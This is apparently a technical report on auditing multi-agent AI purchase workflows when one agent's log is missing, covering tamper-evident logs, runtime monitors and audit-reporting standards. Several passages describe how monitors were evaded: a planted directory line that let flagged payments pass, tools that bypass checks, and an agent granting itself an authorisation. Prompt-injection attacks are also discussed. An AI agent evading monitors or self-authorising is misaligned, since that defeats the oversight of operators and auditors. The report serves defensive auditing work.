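Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, combine signatures with numbered logs and regular checks by other machines. Each machine, or node, records every message it sends or receives. Entry k has a number sₖ, a type tₖ such as "send" or "receive", and content cₖ. A hash chain links the entries, with hₖ as the fingerprint of entry k:

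hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, sₖ, tₖ, H(cₖ))

The node signs the pair (sₖ, hₖ), which commits it to that entry and all earlier ones. A sender attaches this signed commitment to its message, and the receiver returns its own with the acknowledgement. Neither node can later deny the exchange or invent a message from the other.

Applying this to R5 would give the auditor r's order of events without r's log. Suppose r numbers the sending of "ok" 1, the sending of "clear" 2 and the receipt of "ask" 3. Then b holds r's signature on numbers 1 and 3, and p holds r's signature on number 2. Because PeerReview allows gaps, r could try to cheat by skipping some numbers and later giving "ask" a lower number than "ok". But r's signature on "ok" already covers all earlier entries, and these cannot include a request that r could not predict. The auditor can expose the cheating by asking r for the values that connect the two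 entries. These values need not reveal any text, because the formula uses only a fingerprint of the content.

A dishonest node might also keep two logs. In R3, r could show b a log with a refusal and p a log with an approval. PeerReview therefore assigns each node several witnesses, who collect its signed commitments from everyone it deals with. The witnesses ask for the log entries that connect these commitments, and a node with two logs cannot supply them. They also replay the log by starting a reference copy of the node's software from a saved state, giving it the recorded inputs and comparing its outputs with the recorded ones. A node that doesn't respond remains under suspicion until it does.

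Haeberlen and colleagues prove two guarantees. If a node breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct node, even indirectly, every correct node will eventually expose or permanently suspect at least one of the faulty nodes involved. And no correct node will ever expose another correct node or suspect it forever. The guarantees depend on six assumptions, some of which are doubtful for r:

| Assumption | Does it hold for r? |
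|---|---|
| The same state and inputs always give the same outputs | usually not, if r uses a language model |
| Messages between correct nodes eventually arrive if resent often enough | usually |
| Nobody can produce two texts with the same fingerprint | yes, with a modern hash function |
| Each node has a signing key tied to one identity, and nobody else can forge its signature | only if the owners set this up |
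| Witnesses have a reference copy of the software and can save and restore its state | only if r's operator shares it |
| Each node, or at least one of its witnesses, is correct | yes, if an independent auditor acts as a witness |

The measured overhead was moderate. On 2007 hardware, signatures added about 1.5 milliseconds to each call. With two witnesses per node, a file server handled about a third as many requests, because each server also had to replay the work of two others. With five witnesses, average traffic per node in an email system rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that guaranteed detection would limit the email system to about 130 nodes, but that accepting a tiny chance of missing a fault would allow more than 10,000. Both limits are far above the three nodes in the purchase.

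### Why replay is harder with a language model

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so r may answer the same request with "ok" one time and "refuse" the next. Haeberlen and colleagues solve this for ordinary programs by recording the random number generator's seed, but the seed may not be enough for a language model. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* limits its guarantee to what was logged at the time, because an agent's outputs are not exactly reproducible on hardware whose results vary. A different answer on replay therefore doesn't prove that r did anything wrong.

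One way around this is to log the model's answers as inputs and replay only the ordinary code around the model. The replay could then show whether r's code sent "ok" without the model's approval, but not whether the model should have approved. The witnesses would still need a copy of that code.

Checking message order avoids the problem because the check takes the answers from the log and never runs r. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest comparing the secure record with a formal specification where one exists, and the purchase protocol is such a specification. However, the order check can miss errors that a replay would catch. If r were a fixed program that approves purchases under 500 euros, a replay would expose an approval for 900 euros. The order check would accept it unless the labels or the protocol included the amount.

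### Choose which log to ask for next

Suppose the logs of both r and p are missing, and the auditor can get only one of them. If all the available logs are complete and genuine, the auditor can detect these breaches:

| Breach | b's log only | b's and p's | b's and r's |
|---|---|---|---|
| b pays before "ok" arrives | yes | yes | yes |
| p takes the payment and never sends "paid" | yes | yes | yes |
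| r never answers | yes | yes | yes |
| r sends "refuse" to b and "clear" to p | no | yes | yes |
| r never sends "clear", but p accepts the payment | no | yes | yes |
| p confirms the payment before "clear" arrives | no | yes | no |
| r sends "clear" before "ok" | no | no | yes |
| r approves before "ask" arrives | no | no | yes |
| r forwards the request to an outsider | no | no | yes |
| Total | 3 | 6 | 8 |

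On this count, r's log adds the most. But it may add nothing if r's operator is willing to falsify it, because the operator can write whichever permitted sequence matches b's log, and the total falls back to three. In that case p's log is the better choice. A gateway beside r that someone else runs is better still. With its records, the auditor would detect the same eight breaches as with an honest log from r, as long as all of r's traffic passes through the gateway and it records the order correctly. The count also weights every breach equally, so an auditor who worries mainly about p may choose differently. The auditor needs all three logs to detect all nine breaches.

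For larger systems, *Fault Diagnosis with Static and Dynamic Observers* (Cassez and Tripakis, 2008) states the choice of which events to observe as a mathematical problem. Given a finite machine with a set of events Σ and a hidden fault, the task is to find the smallest set Σₒ ⊆ Σ that makes the fault diagnosable for an observer who sees only those events. In one of the paper's examples, the machine emits a and then b after the fault, but only one of the two if there is no fault. Observing a alone or b alone is not enough, so the smallest set is {a, b}.

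The twin-machine test can check any one set of observation points, but finding the smallest set is NP-complete, as Yoo and Lafortune (2002) proved in *NP-completeness of sensor selection problems arising in partially observed discrete-event systems*. A computer can still try all of the roughly one million sets that 20 possible points allow, but 40 points allow about a trillion. Adding deadlines makes the problem even harder (PSPACE-complete), according to *Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems* (2010).

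The smallest set may not be the cheapest. Rohloff, Khuller and Kortsarz (2005), in *Approximating the Minimal Sensor Selection for Supervisory Control*, study a related problem, in which a controller must observe enough to prevent forbidden events. In their example, one sensor that costs 7 is enough, but so are two others that cost 4 and 2, for a total of 6. They show that even finding a good approximation to the cheapest set probably takes more than polynomial time.

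An observer can also save effort by switching sensors on only when needed. Cassez and Tripakis show that checking a plan for when to switch them on takes polynomial time, but their method for computing every plan that works within a given delay can take doubly exponential time.

These results assume one observer who sees all the chosen events in order. When the logs have separate clocks, Tripakis's undecidability result applies even to checking a single set of logs. The purchase protocol is small enough that the auditor can try all eight combinations of the three agents' logs.

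### Check a log without reading it

Sharing only a list of event labels often keeps enough confidential, but the list still reveals how many requests r refuses, which a competitor might like to know. The operators could instead send their labels to a third party they all trust to keep them private and run the check correctly. The third party would then give the auditor only the verdict.

A zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the evidence behind it, could remove the need for that trust. The operator of r would first give the auditor a fingerprint of r's log, and then prove that a log with this fingerprint fits the protocol together with the logs of b and p. Confirming a known successful path through the check takes only one step per event, even though finding one can take a long time. Cryptographers showed in the 1980s that, under standard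 assumptions, zero-knowledge proofs exist for every statement that is easy to confirm in this way. That result does not settle how much computing such a proof would need for a large agent workflow. The proof would still be valid if r's operator committed to a false log that fits.

Encrypted receipts can also reveal usage patterns. In Sello, the outer part of each receipt must stay readable so that the owner can find the receipt and check the signature. This part identifies the service's signing key and contains a fingerprint of the agent's token. Anyone who reads the public log could therefore count how often an agent used a particular token with a particular service, even without reading the encrypted contents.

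### Agree on identities and records in advance

Signatures are useful only if the auditor knows whose key made them. One current proposal for this is AIMS, a draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. According to Zhao, AIMS treats an agent as a client of OAuth, a widely used system for giving programs limited permissions. A separate authorization server issues each permission and keeps its own record.

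Zhao uses an invented case to show why the separate record matters. A firm claims that a person approves every external email from its agent. The agent's log for one email contains a confirmation from its own chat window, and the mail gateway confirms delivery. But the authorization server's log contains no permission for that email, so if that log is complete, the claim is false. In the purchase, r could also issue approvals through an authorization server that r's operator does not control. The draft's minimum log fields would not be enough, because they include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. The auditor might learn that b had permission to pay, but not whom. AIMS is also unfinished and creates no legal duty.

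Several projects produce signed records of agents' actions, but they differ in who holds the signing key. According to Figuera's survey, the agent's platform signs the records in Agent Receipts, the agent itself signs them in the Agent Passport System, and an operator-controlled gateway signs them in the internet draft AgentROA. Signet also lets the MCP server sign its responses. If r's operator controls the key, the signature proves only that the operator vouches for the record.

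Until such standards settle, the owners can put most of this in their contracts. For the purchase, the contract could require r to repeat b's random number, sign and number its messages, and route its traffic through a gateway that neither r's operator nor b's controls. It should name who writes each record and give the auditor the right to a log of event labels. It also needs a consequence for failing to supply records. PeerReview lets correct nodes stop dealing with a suspected node until it responds, and a contract could likewise let b's operator suspend purchases through r until the missing records arrive.

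## Judge how well such checks work on AI agents

Mahe and colleagues' proofs hold for AI agents as well as conventional programs, but they don't establish how often a check would catch a breach in practice. Measuring that takes experiments, and no published study seems to have checked AI agents' logs against a protocol when some agents' entire logs were missing. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) covers multi-agent systems with gaps in the record, but each gap represents a single missing event.

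Six other studies provide indirect evidence. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed selected evidence from agents' records and tested whether proper and improper runs still looked different. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded tool calls against temporal rules. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated agents that plan medical evacuations and military supply runs. The other three are Ferrando's AgenticRV, Bollig's monitor for coding agents, and Albayaydh and Zhao's negotiation experiments.

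| Study | Form of the rules | Test data | What the check observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | duties with conditions and deadlines | 450 pairs of runs | the full record, then the same record without one kind of evidence |
| Ferrando | past-time temporal logic, plus a program that checks content | two sets of seven scripted sequences | all relevant tool calls; in one test, only those sent through MCP |
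| Kekatos and colleagues (tool calls) | first-order temporal logic with time limits | 6,803 AgentDojo runs, 483 from STAC, 571 from R-Judge | every tool call by a single agent |
| Kekatos and colleagues (evacuation) | separate rules for location, time and text | 18 designed scenarios and 400 random ones in each military setting | every call by a single agent |
| Bollig | Causal Past Logic, a temporal logic over sequence charts | timing tests and six generated workflows | every agent |
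| Albayaydh and Zhao | message formats with conditions on their fields | 30 negotiations per condition, 30 auctions per model | every message |

Yu and colleagues, Ferrando, and Kekatos and colleagues (in the tool-call study) varied how much evidence the check received, but none removed an agent's entire log.

### What happens when evidence is missing

Yu and colleagues give the example of a procurement agent that learns its approval has been revoked but places the order anyway. It must then cancel the order by a deadline. If the log contains no cancellation, either the agent never cancelled or it cancelled through a channel that nobody recorded. The verdict can therefore be "no violation", "violation" or "undetermined".

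To measure how much such checks depend on particular records, Yu and colleagues built 450 pairs of runs, with both runs in a pair under the same rule. People who labelled the full records found that in 398 pairs, one run kept the rule and the other broke it. With the full evidence, the two runs looked identical to a judge in only 4 of these 398 pairs. After the researchers removed one kind of evidence from each pair, the runs looked identical in 328 (82%). Putting the evidence back made the runs distinguishable again in 321 of those 328 pairs.

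One kind of evidence the researchers removed was proof that an agent had received a message. Removing it comes closest to losing the receiver's log, and it made 69 of 80 pairs identical. These pairs resemble R1, where r approved the purchase after receiving the request, and R5, where r approved it before. The researchers built the pairs to test the evidence they later removed, so the 82% figure is not the chance that a missing log hides a breach. Losing an agent's whole log would also remove several kinds of evidence at once, though other agents' logs might replace some of it.

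Yu and colleagues also tested their own program, CAVERT, in which a language model extracts facts from the logs and fixed rules then give the verdict. On 180 runs without delivery receipts and several other confirmations, CAVERT gave the right verdict 66.1% of the time, compared with 57.2% for a simpler set of rules. It reported "no violation" in 25 of the 76 runs that the remaining evidence could not settle.

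Ferrando's test is closer to removing an agent. A workflow approves incident reports locally and sends them out through MCP. One monitor requires each report to follow an approval for the same incident, and another checks the report's destination and text. The test contained eight reports, two of them legitimate. When the monitors received events from both parts of the workflow, they let the two legitimate reports through and blocked the other six. When the first monitor received only the MCP events, it blocked all eight, because its rule required approval events it no longer received.

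Lifeline removal would avoid those two false alarms by deleting the approval from the rule. But it would probably also let through three of the bad reports, whose only fault was a missing or invalid approval. This follows from the rules, but Ferrando did not test it.

### How well temporal rules catch attacks

In the tool-call study, Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules. Each requires approval before a risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, making a payment, sending information out or changing a device's settings. They checked three existing collections of records against these rules. AgentDojo includes runs in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent reads. STAC contains chains of tool calls that look harmless one at a time but cause harm together. R-Judge contains agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

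| Records | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, runs with GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | no harmless runs in the collection |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

At these rates, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs contain a successful attack. With the AgentDojo figures, the rules would flag about 7 of those 10, along with 290 of the 990 harmless runs.

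The figures are also weak evidence about checking the order of events. None of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval, because the user writes one message at the start and cannot approve anything later. The rules therefore flag every risky action, as a list of risky tool names would. In STAC, only 3 of the 483 runs contain permission before the harmful step.

Rules that refer to earlier data did better. In one pair of banking runs, the agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money in the same order, so an order check would pass both. In the proper run, the money goes to a supplier listed in the transactions, but in the attacked run it goes to an account number that appears only in an email. When Kekatos and colleagues flagged only payments to payees that had not appeared in earlier account data, false alarms in the banking runs fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, while detection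 fell from 79.2% to 70.0%.

An attacker could defeat this rule by planting a line that looked like a directory entry. That line made 94% of the 403 flagged banking runs pass. A stricter rule accepts a payee only if the name was returned by a lookup the agent had made. It stopped all of these evasions without changing the detection or false-alarm rate. An interaction can express the part of the stricter rule that requires each answer to follow a matching request, but comparing account numbers requires a more expressive language.

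The evacuation study tested temporal rules alone and then with other kinds of rules, on an agent that handles casualty records, routes and authorisations. Seven of nine designed attacks succeeded against temporal rules alone, and four succeeded after rules about text were added. With rules about location as well, none succeeded under the strictest setting, and the full set of rules also stopped every attack in the random scenarios. But Kekatos and colleagues designed the attacks against their own rules, so an attack designed by someone else might still succeed.

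One of the temporal violations in that study involved a deadline. A monitor without time limits detected the violation at five of six points and missed only a launch that came too late. An interaction has no time limits either, so it would also miss the late launch.

The study also found two ways around the rules. Three tools could store a casualty record without triggering the check, and the agent could grant itself an authorisation that the rules required. In the purchase, the auditor should therefore identify every way b can pay and confirm that each "ok" came from r, not from b.

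### What share of failures message order could reveal

AI agents can fail at a task even if every message follows the protocol. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a widely used classification of such failures with 14 types in three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes 41.77% of failures to problems with the specification, 36.94% to misalignment between agents and 21.30% to faulty verification of the result.

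These categories are too broad to show which failures an order check could catch. Misalignment, for example, includes both restarting a conversation, which changes the sequence of messages, and drifting away from the task, which may not. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists rates of 2.2% for restarts and 7.4% for task drift.

A newer classification allows a rough estimate. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 failed debates between language models that exchanged answers over several rounds. They also compared failed debates with 500 successful ones. The first three columns below contain their results for five kinds of failure, and the last column is this report's interpretation of their categories.

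| Kind of failure | Failed debates | Successful debates | Where an auditor could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery: agents do not correct an error | 94% | 37% | content only |
| Consensus: agents agree too early or for bad reasons | 93% | 51% | content only |
| Coordination | 53% | 14% | possibly in message order |
| Use of tools and evidence | 38% | 39% | content only |
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% | possibly in neither |

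Failed debates have 3.13 kinds of failure each on average, because the percentages for the different kinds add up to 313%. Of these, 17% (0.53 per failed debate) are coordination failures, 72% are visible only in content, and 11% are reasoning errors, which may never appear in a message.

The 17% is an upper limit, because a coordination failure doesn't always change the order of messages. For example, a moderator agent can back the wrong answer at the right time. The comparison leaves out a sixth category, communication. Including it would probably lower the share further, because failures such as weak dissent concern the content of messages rather than their order.

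Two other sets of runs show similar limits. Yu and colleagues labelled 360 recorded runs and found 47 violations of their rules across 43 runs. In 37 of the 47, an agent had claimed more than its evidence supported, so an order check could have found at most 10 (21%). *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that about 75% of failures in the multi-agent systems it tested were silent, meaning the system returned a plausible but unusable answer without any error. The other 25% were explicit failures, some of which could leave a conversation visibly unfinished.

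None of these figures measures breaches of a protocol that the agents' owners had agreed on. In debates with a fixed schedule, agents have little chance to send messages out of turn. In the purchase, b can pay without waiting for r, so message order may reveal a larger share of failures. Failures in everyday use may also differ from failures on test tasks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studied incidents in a running agent system that caused no visible task failures and took hours to months to discover.

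A low share of task failures doesn't make the check useless either. If b buys the right printer without approval, the task succeeds but b has broken the protocol. A count of failed tasks leaves out such cases, and they may be common. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2% of the 500 successful debates.

### Whether protocol checks suit AI agents

Agents that use A2A or MCP already send messages in a defined structure, which gives an auditor better material than free conversation. Fixed message types may also help the agents themselves. Albayaydh and Zhao had pairs of agents divide goods that each valued differently, and compared their joint gain with the best possible one:

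| Model | Free conversation | Fixed message types | Fixed types, with a check on each message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Llama model | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Larger Llama model | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

The figures cover only negotiations that ended in a recognised agreement. For the larger model, the gain came from the fixed types, not the check. For the smaller one, the check made results more consistent, reducing their standard deviation from 15.2 to 8.3 percentage points. Neither A2A nor MCP sets the order of messages for a particular purchase, so the owners still have to agree on a protocol.

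Recording messages also takes little time compared with running a language model. In Ferrando's measurements, writing an audit record took less than a tenth of a millisecond per operation. Bollig's monitor also evaluates rules during the run, and took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event in the example with coding agents. It attaches data to every message, and this data grew from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes as the number of agents rose from 2 to 32. An offline auditor doesn't need this data. Despite the low overhead of recording, Wang and colleagues found that existing tools record an agent's own activities well but its interactions with other agents less consistently, and a protocol check depends on those interactions.

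Another advantage is that the auditor does not need the model's weights, prompts or reasoning. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) states as a principle that hidden reasoning cannot support a conclusion unless its effect can be observed. In the evacuation study, Kekatos and colleagues argue that this matters in practice because organisations buy models as finished components and vendors update them on their own schedule. The protocol can still apply after r's operator switches to a new model, even if r's behaviour changes.

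Formal rules take expertise to write, but language models may be able to help. Bollig gave a coding agent running gpt-6-astra two short descriptions of a workflow and had it turn each one into formal rules three times. All six final versions gave the right result in every test case. In one run, the coding agent first applied a condition to the wrong agent's history, and the tests it had written exposed the mistake. Six runs are too few to estimate an error rate, but an owner could use a model to draft a protocol and try the draft on test logs.

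A protocol can leave out small talk and cover only steps with consequences, such as approvals and payments. This helps with a more serious objection, that language models converse too freely for a fixed protocol because they may ask follow-up questions, repeat themselves or combine several steps in one message. The tool-call study provides some support for this approach. Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 conversations from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents must get a customer's confirmation before changing an order or booking. They found explicit permission before the change in 1,039 conversations, and each time the customer was answering a proposal from the agent. So free conversation can contain a clear order of proposal, permission and action if the system gives somebody a chance to approve.

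About 89% of the τ-bench conversations included a change, so in roughly four in ten of those the search found no permission before the change. Either the agents skipped the confirmation or the search missed unusual wording, which is the labelling problem again. Fixed codes for approvals would distinguish the two cases, and the rest of the conversation could stay free-form.

Agents can also create other agents during a run, whereas an interaction has a fixed list of lifelines. Bollig's logic has the same restriction, and one suggested solution is to give simultaneous reviews separate lifelines. An offline auditor can count the agents after the run and write a protocol with a lifeline for each, if someone recorded their creation.

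If r is unlogged, the auditor may not know how many helpers it created. That does not matter as long as every message between the helpers and b or p goes through r, because the auditor can then treat r and its helpers as one unlogged agent and remove them together. If a helper sends "clear" directly to p, p's log will contain an unfamiliar sender, and the auditor has to find out whether r authorised it. This approach follows from how lifeline removal works, but there seems to be no test of it on AI agents.

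The hardest objection to answer is that agents can do harm through messages the protocol permits. Albayaydh and Zhao also ran auctions in which bidding one's true valuation is the best strategy. With both models, the bidder who valued the item most won it in all 30 auctions. But the winner bid its exact valuation in all 30 with one model and in only 1 of 30 with the other. Every message could have followed the protocol in both cases, and an auditor would need the bidders' private valuations to notice the difference.

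Adding a content check helps when the harmful content is in the messages. In another of Ferrando's experiments, a scripted workflow made 34 tool requests, 6 of them unsafe. A temporal monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, and a content monitor alone let through two different ones. Together they blocked all six without blocking a safe request. For the purchase, the auditor could check the order of events, compare the approved amount with the payment, and have someone read the approvals. Because r is unlogged, that reader would have only the text that r sent to b and p, and r could have written a well-worded approval without opening the request.

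## Report the result in an audit

Financial auditors often have to report on organisations whose records they could not see in full. Most of their rules also apply to an unlogged agent. This section uses the rules of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB).

### Limited assurance does not make up for a missing log

The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers audits of anything other than past financial accounts, which could include the conduct of agents. It distinguishes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states the conclusion positively, for example "the purchases followed the protocol". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a problem. ICAEW's *limited assurance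 vs reasonable assurance* points out that even reasonable assurance leaves some risk of a wrong conclusion.

Offering limited rather than reasonable assurance does not make up for r's missing log. The two levels differ in how much work the auditor plans to do, and no amount of work on b's and p's logs will replace r's. The IAASB also requires limited assurance to be meaningful, so it should raise the reader's confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount. In R5, r approved a purchase before receiving the request, but the auditor could still honestly write "nothing has come to our attention to suggest that r approved a purchase before receiving the request". The check cannot detect a breach like this, so it gives no assurance about it at either level.

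One report can contain conclusions at different levels of assurance. With complete and genuine logs from b and p, the auditor could give reasonable assurance that b never paid before receiving "ok", but draw no conclusion about when r approved.

### Qualify the conclusion or decline to give one

Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence faces a scope limitation and has to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one (a disclaimer) or withdraw. A missing log does not create a scope limitation if other evidence is enough, such as a reliable gateway record in place of r's log.

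For choosing between them, the best guide is the standard for financial statements, the IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*:

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found an error | qualified opinion | adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get the evidence | qualified opinion | disclaimer |

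Roughly, a problem is pervasive if it extends beyond particular items, affects a large share of the accounts, or is fundamental to understanding them. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) still uses this definition.

The IAASB illustrates the difference with two model reports. In both, another company refuses to give the auditor access to its management and auditors. In one, that company is a foreign associate whose possible effect on the accounts is limited, so the auditor qualifies the opinion. In the other, it is a joint venture that makes up more than 90% of the group's net assets, so the auditor gives no opinion.

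No such percentage exists for agents, so the auditor has to consider what readers want to know. If they want to know whether r properly reviewed every purchase before payment, r's log is central and the auditor should disclaim a conclusion. If they want to know only whether b and p sent their messages in the right order, the missing log matters much less, because the available logs record every event at b and p. If the unlogged agent only sent delivery notices, a qualified conclusion would probably be enough.

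A qualified opinion must use the phrase "except for the possible effects of" the missing evidence. The IAASB rejects "subject to" as not clear or forceful enough. It also forbids auditors from disclaiming an opinion on the accounts as a whole and giving a clean opinion on one part in the same report, because the two would contradict each other. An auditor who wants to report on b and p without a log from r should therefore agree on that narrower question at the start.

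The auditor's response also depends on when the limitation is imposed. Suppose b's operator wants to hire the auditor but forbids any contact with r's operator. If the auditor expects this to lead to a disclaimer, ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to turn down the work, unless the law requires the auditor to accept it. If b's operator imposes the ban after the auditor has accepted the work, the auditor should ask for its removal and look for other evidence before modifying the conclusion.

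### Include the unlogged agent or carve it out

Auditors who report on service providers often meet subcontractors they cannot examine. The standard for these reports, the IAASB's *ISAE 3402, Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), has two methods for dealing with subcontractors. Ciferi explains them with a company that outsources payroll to provider A, which outsources its data hosting to provider B. Under the inclusive method, A's report also describes B's controls, and the auditor tests them. Under the carve-out method, the report names B and describes its services but omits its controls. The audit firm Schellman links the choice of method to whether the subcontractor will cooperate fully.

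In the purchase, r is the subcontractor. With the inclusive method, r's operator supplies a log and the auditor checks all twelve events. With a carve-out, the auditor describes r's role, removes r from the protocol and checks the other eight events. Lifeline removal is much like a carve-out, because it leaves out what happens at r but keeps what r delivers to the others, b?ok and p?clear.

The parties must agree on a carve-out in advance. If the auditor has promised a conclusion on all three agents and r's operator then refuses to hand over its log, calling r "carved out" would hide a scope limitation.

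Even an agreed carve-out can mislead, because someone who reads only the first page of a clean report may assume that it covers the review. The title or opening sentence should therefore state that the audit excludes r. The auditor can still examine how b's operator supervises r.

### Where the check falls in frameworks for AI audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable AI systems:

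| Level | Typical access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | queries to the system and a few internal documents | most of what the company says |
| AAL-2 | partial access to the system's internals, samples of training and testing logs, staff interviews | that the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3 | full access to models, with continuous monitoring | that the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
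| AAL-4 | tamper-evident logs throughout, unannounced inspections | that nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels not yet feasible. The levels apply to whole companies, so a check on purchase logs alone isn't enough to assign one. Judged only by what the auditor takes on trust, the check resembles AAL-1 if the operators choose the logs and AAL-2 if the auditor samples them, though this placement is an inference. Tamper-evident logs from b and p would add one ingredient of AAL-4, but the whole audit would not reach that level while r remains unlogged.

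*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) classifies investigations by what the investigator can access. Access is grey-box if the investigator has logs of an agent's actions but not the model's internals, and black-box if they have only inputs and outputs. So the purchase auditor has grey-box access to b and p, and at best black-box access to r.

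One paper recommends grading confidence in each claim separately. In its invented case, a financial adviser agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The report assigns high confidence to the claim that poisoned training data was involved, because the model's provider examined the data. It assigns medium confidence to the account based on the deploying firm's logs, and low confidence to what outsiders observed. This approach suits partial logs well, although nobody has yet tested it on a body of real investigations.

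In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) instead assess each stage of a system's development and use against best practices, by interviewing the people involved and examining data, models and experimental results. If r's operator cooperated, such an assessment could show how carefully the operator built and tested r, but not what r did in a particular purchase.

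Access labels can also mean different things in different papers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean limited access to a model's internals, such as its activations. An auditor with b's complete message log has grey-box access under Dehghantanha and Homayoun's definition but not under this one. Listing the available logs is safer than relying on a label.

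### What another auditor needs to repeat the check

The IAASB requires a file from which an experienced auditor with no connection to the case can understand the work, the evidence and the main judgements. Brundage and colleagues also want other auditors with the same access to be able to reproduce the key steps. A protocol check is well suited to this, because the same input and settings give the same verdict unless the search runs out of time. For the purchase, the file should contain:

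| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Question | the agents and period covered, and any agent carved out |
| Protocol | the full term, its version, who approved it and when |
| Log inventory | for each agent: who held the log, its class, clock and fingerprint; for r, when the auditor asked and what the operator answered |
| Labelling | the rules, who or what applied them, and the measured error rate with its sample size |
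| Check | exact, prefix or slice, and the agents removed |
| Tool | name, version, settings, time limit and any limit on simulated events |
| Verdicts | numbers of passes, failures, inconclusive results and timeouts |
| Detection power | the share of planted breaches that failed, and how the auditor planted them |
| Undetectable breaches | for example, r approves before the request arrives |

The file should also list every repeated run and the reason for it. Otherwise an auditor could keep changing labels until a record passed and report only the last result. To guard against this, Brundage and colleagues suggest registering the method and the criteria before anyone knows the results.

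If an outside specialist writes the protocol term or runs the tool, the auditor is still responsible for the conclusion and must assess the specialist's competence and objectivity. The IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on outside experts for assurance work that begins on or after 15 December 2026.

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and publish a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. An auditor may want to keep the detailed list of undetectable breaches out of the summary, since a dishonest operator could learn from it what would go unnoticed. But the summary must still make clear that the check did not cover r's own conduct.

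### Two model findings

These findings assume that the auditor has already checked the order numbers, labels and fingerprints. The first is for R1, the ordinary approved purchase:

> Purchase R1 passed an exact check. The buyer's and payment agent's logs are complete and match an approved purchase under version 1.2 of the protocol. The reviewer's operator supplied no log, so the auditor draws no conclusion about whether the reviewer had the request before approving it, in what order it sent its answers, or whether it forwarded the request to anyone else.

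The audit can justifiably state "The buyer and the payment agent sent their messages in a permitted order," provided their logs are genuine. The pass does not justify "All agents complied with the protocol," because it shows only that some permitted run fits the logs. R5 leaves the same logs, even though r approved too early in that run.

In R3, the two logs contradict each other:

> Purchase R3 fails the prefix check. The buyer's log contains a refusal from the reviewer, but the payment agent's log contains a clearance from the reviewer for the same order. No purchase that follows the protocol could produce both entries. Neither log shows a payment. The reviewer's operator supplied no log and the messages are unsigned, so the auditor cannot determine whether the reviewer sent both.

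The reviewer may well have breached the protocol, but a false log entry or a message from an impostor could have caused the same conflict, so it would be wrong to report that "The reviewer breached the protocol." It would also be wrong to call the result "inconclusive" because r has no log, since the conflict is real whatever r's log contains. When an auditor has both a scope limitation and a known error to report, the IAASB requires a clear description of each.

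### Let the auditor choose the purchases

Suppose the operators of b and p hand over the logs of 59 purchases and all of them pass. If the operators chose the purchases, this proves little, because they could have run the check first. Even if 100 out of 1,000 purchases contain a breach that the check would detect, the operators have 900 without one to choose from. If the auditor picks 59 at random instead, the chance of missing all 100 is about 0.2%. Brundage and colleagues also recommend sampling logs at random to guard against selective disclosure.

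If a share f of all purchases would fail the check, the chance that n randomly chosen purchases all pass is about

(1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of purchases contained a detectable breach, a random sample of 59 would include none of them with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So if none of the 59 fail, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of purchases contain a detectable breach. To lower that limit to 1%, the auditor would need to check 299 purchases and find no failures.

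The limit does not apply to undetectable breaches such as R5. Even for detectable breaches, 5% of 1,000 purchases is 50, which may be too many if the payments are large. Because the check is fast, the auditor might as well check every purchase if the agents use fixed codes and the operators can export all their logs.

If sampling is necessary, the auditor can make it hard to manipulate:

1. Get a list of all purchases from a source the operators cannot edit. Bank records are a useful cross-check, but they leave out refused purchases.
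2. Have the operators submit fingerprints of all their logs before the draw, so that they cannot alter the chosen ones afterwards.
3. Draw order numbers at random, and ask both operators for the logs of the same purchases.
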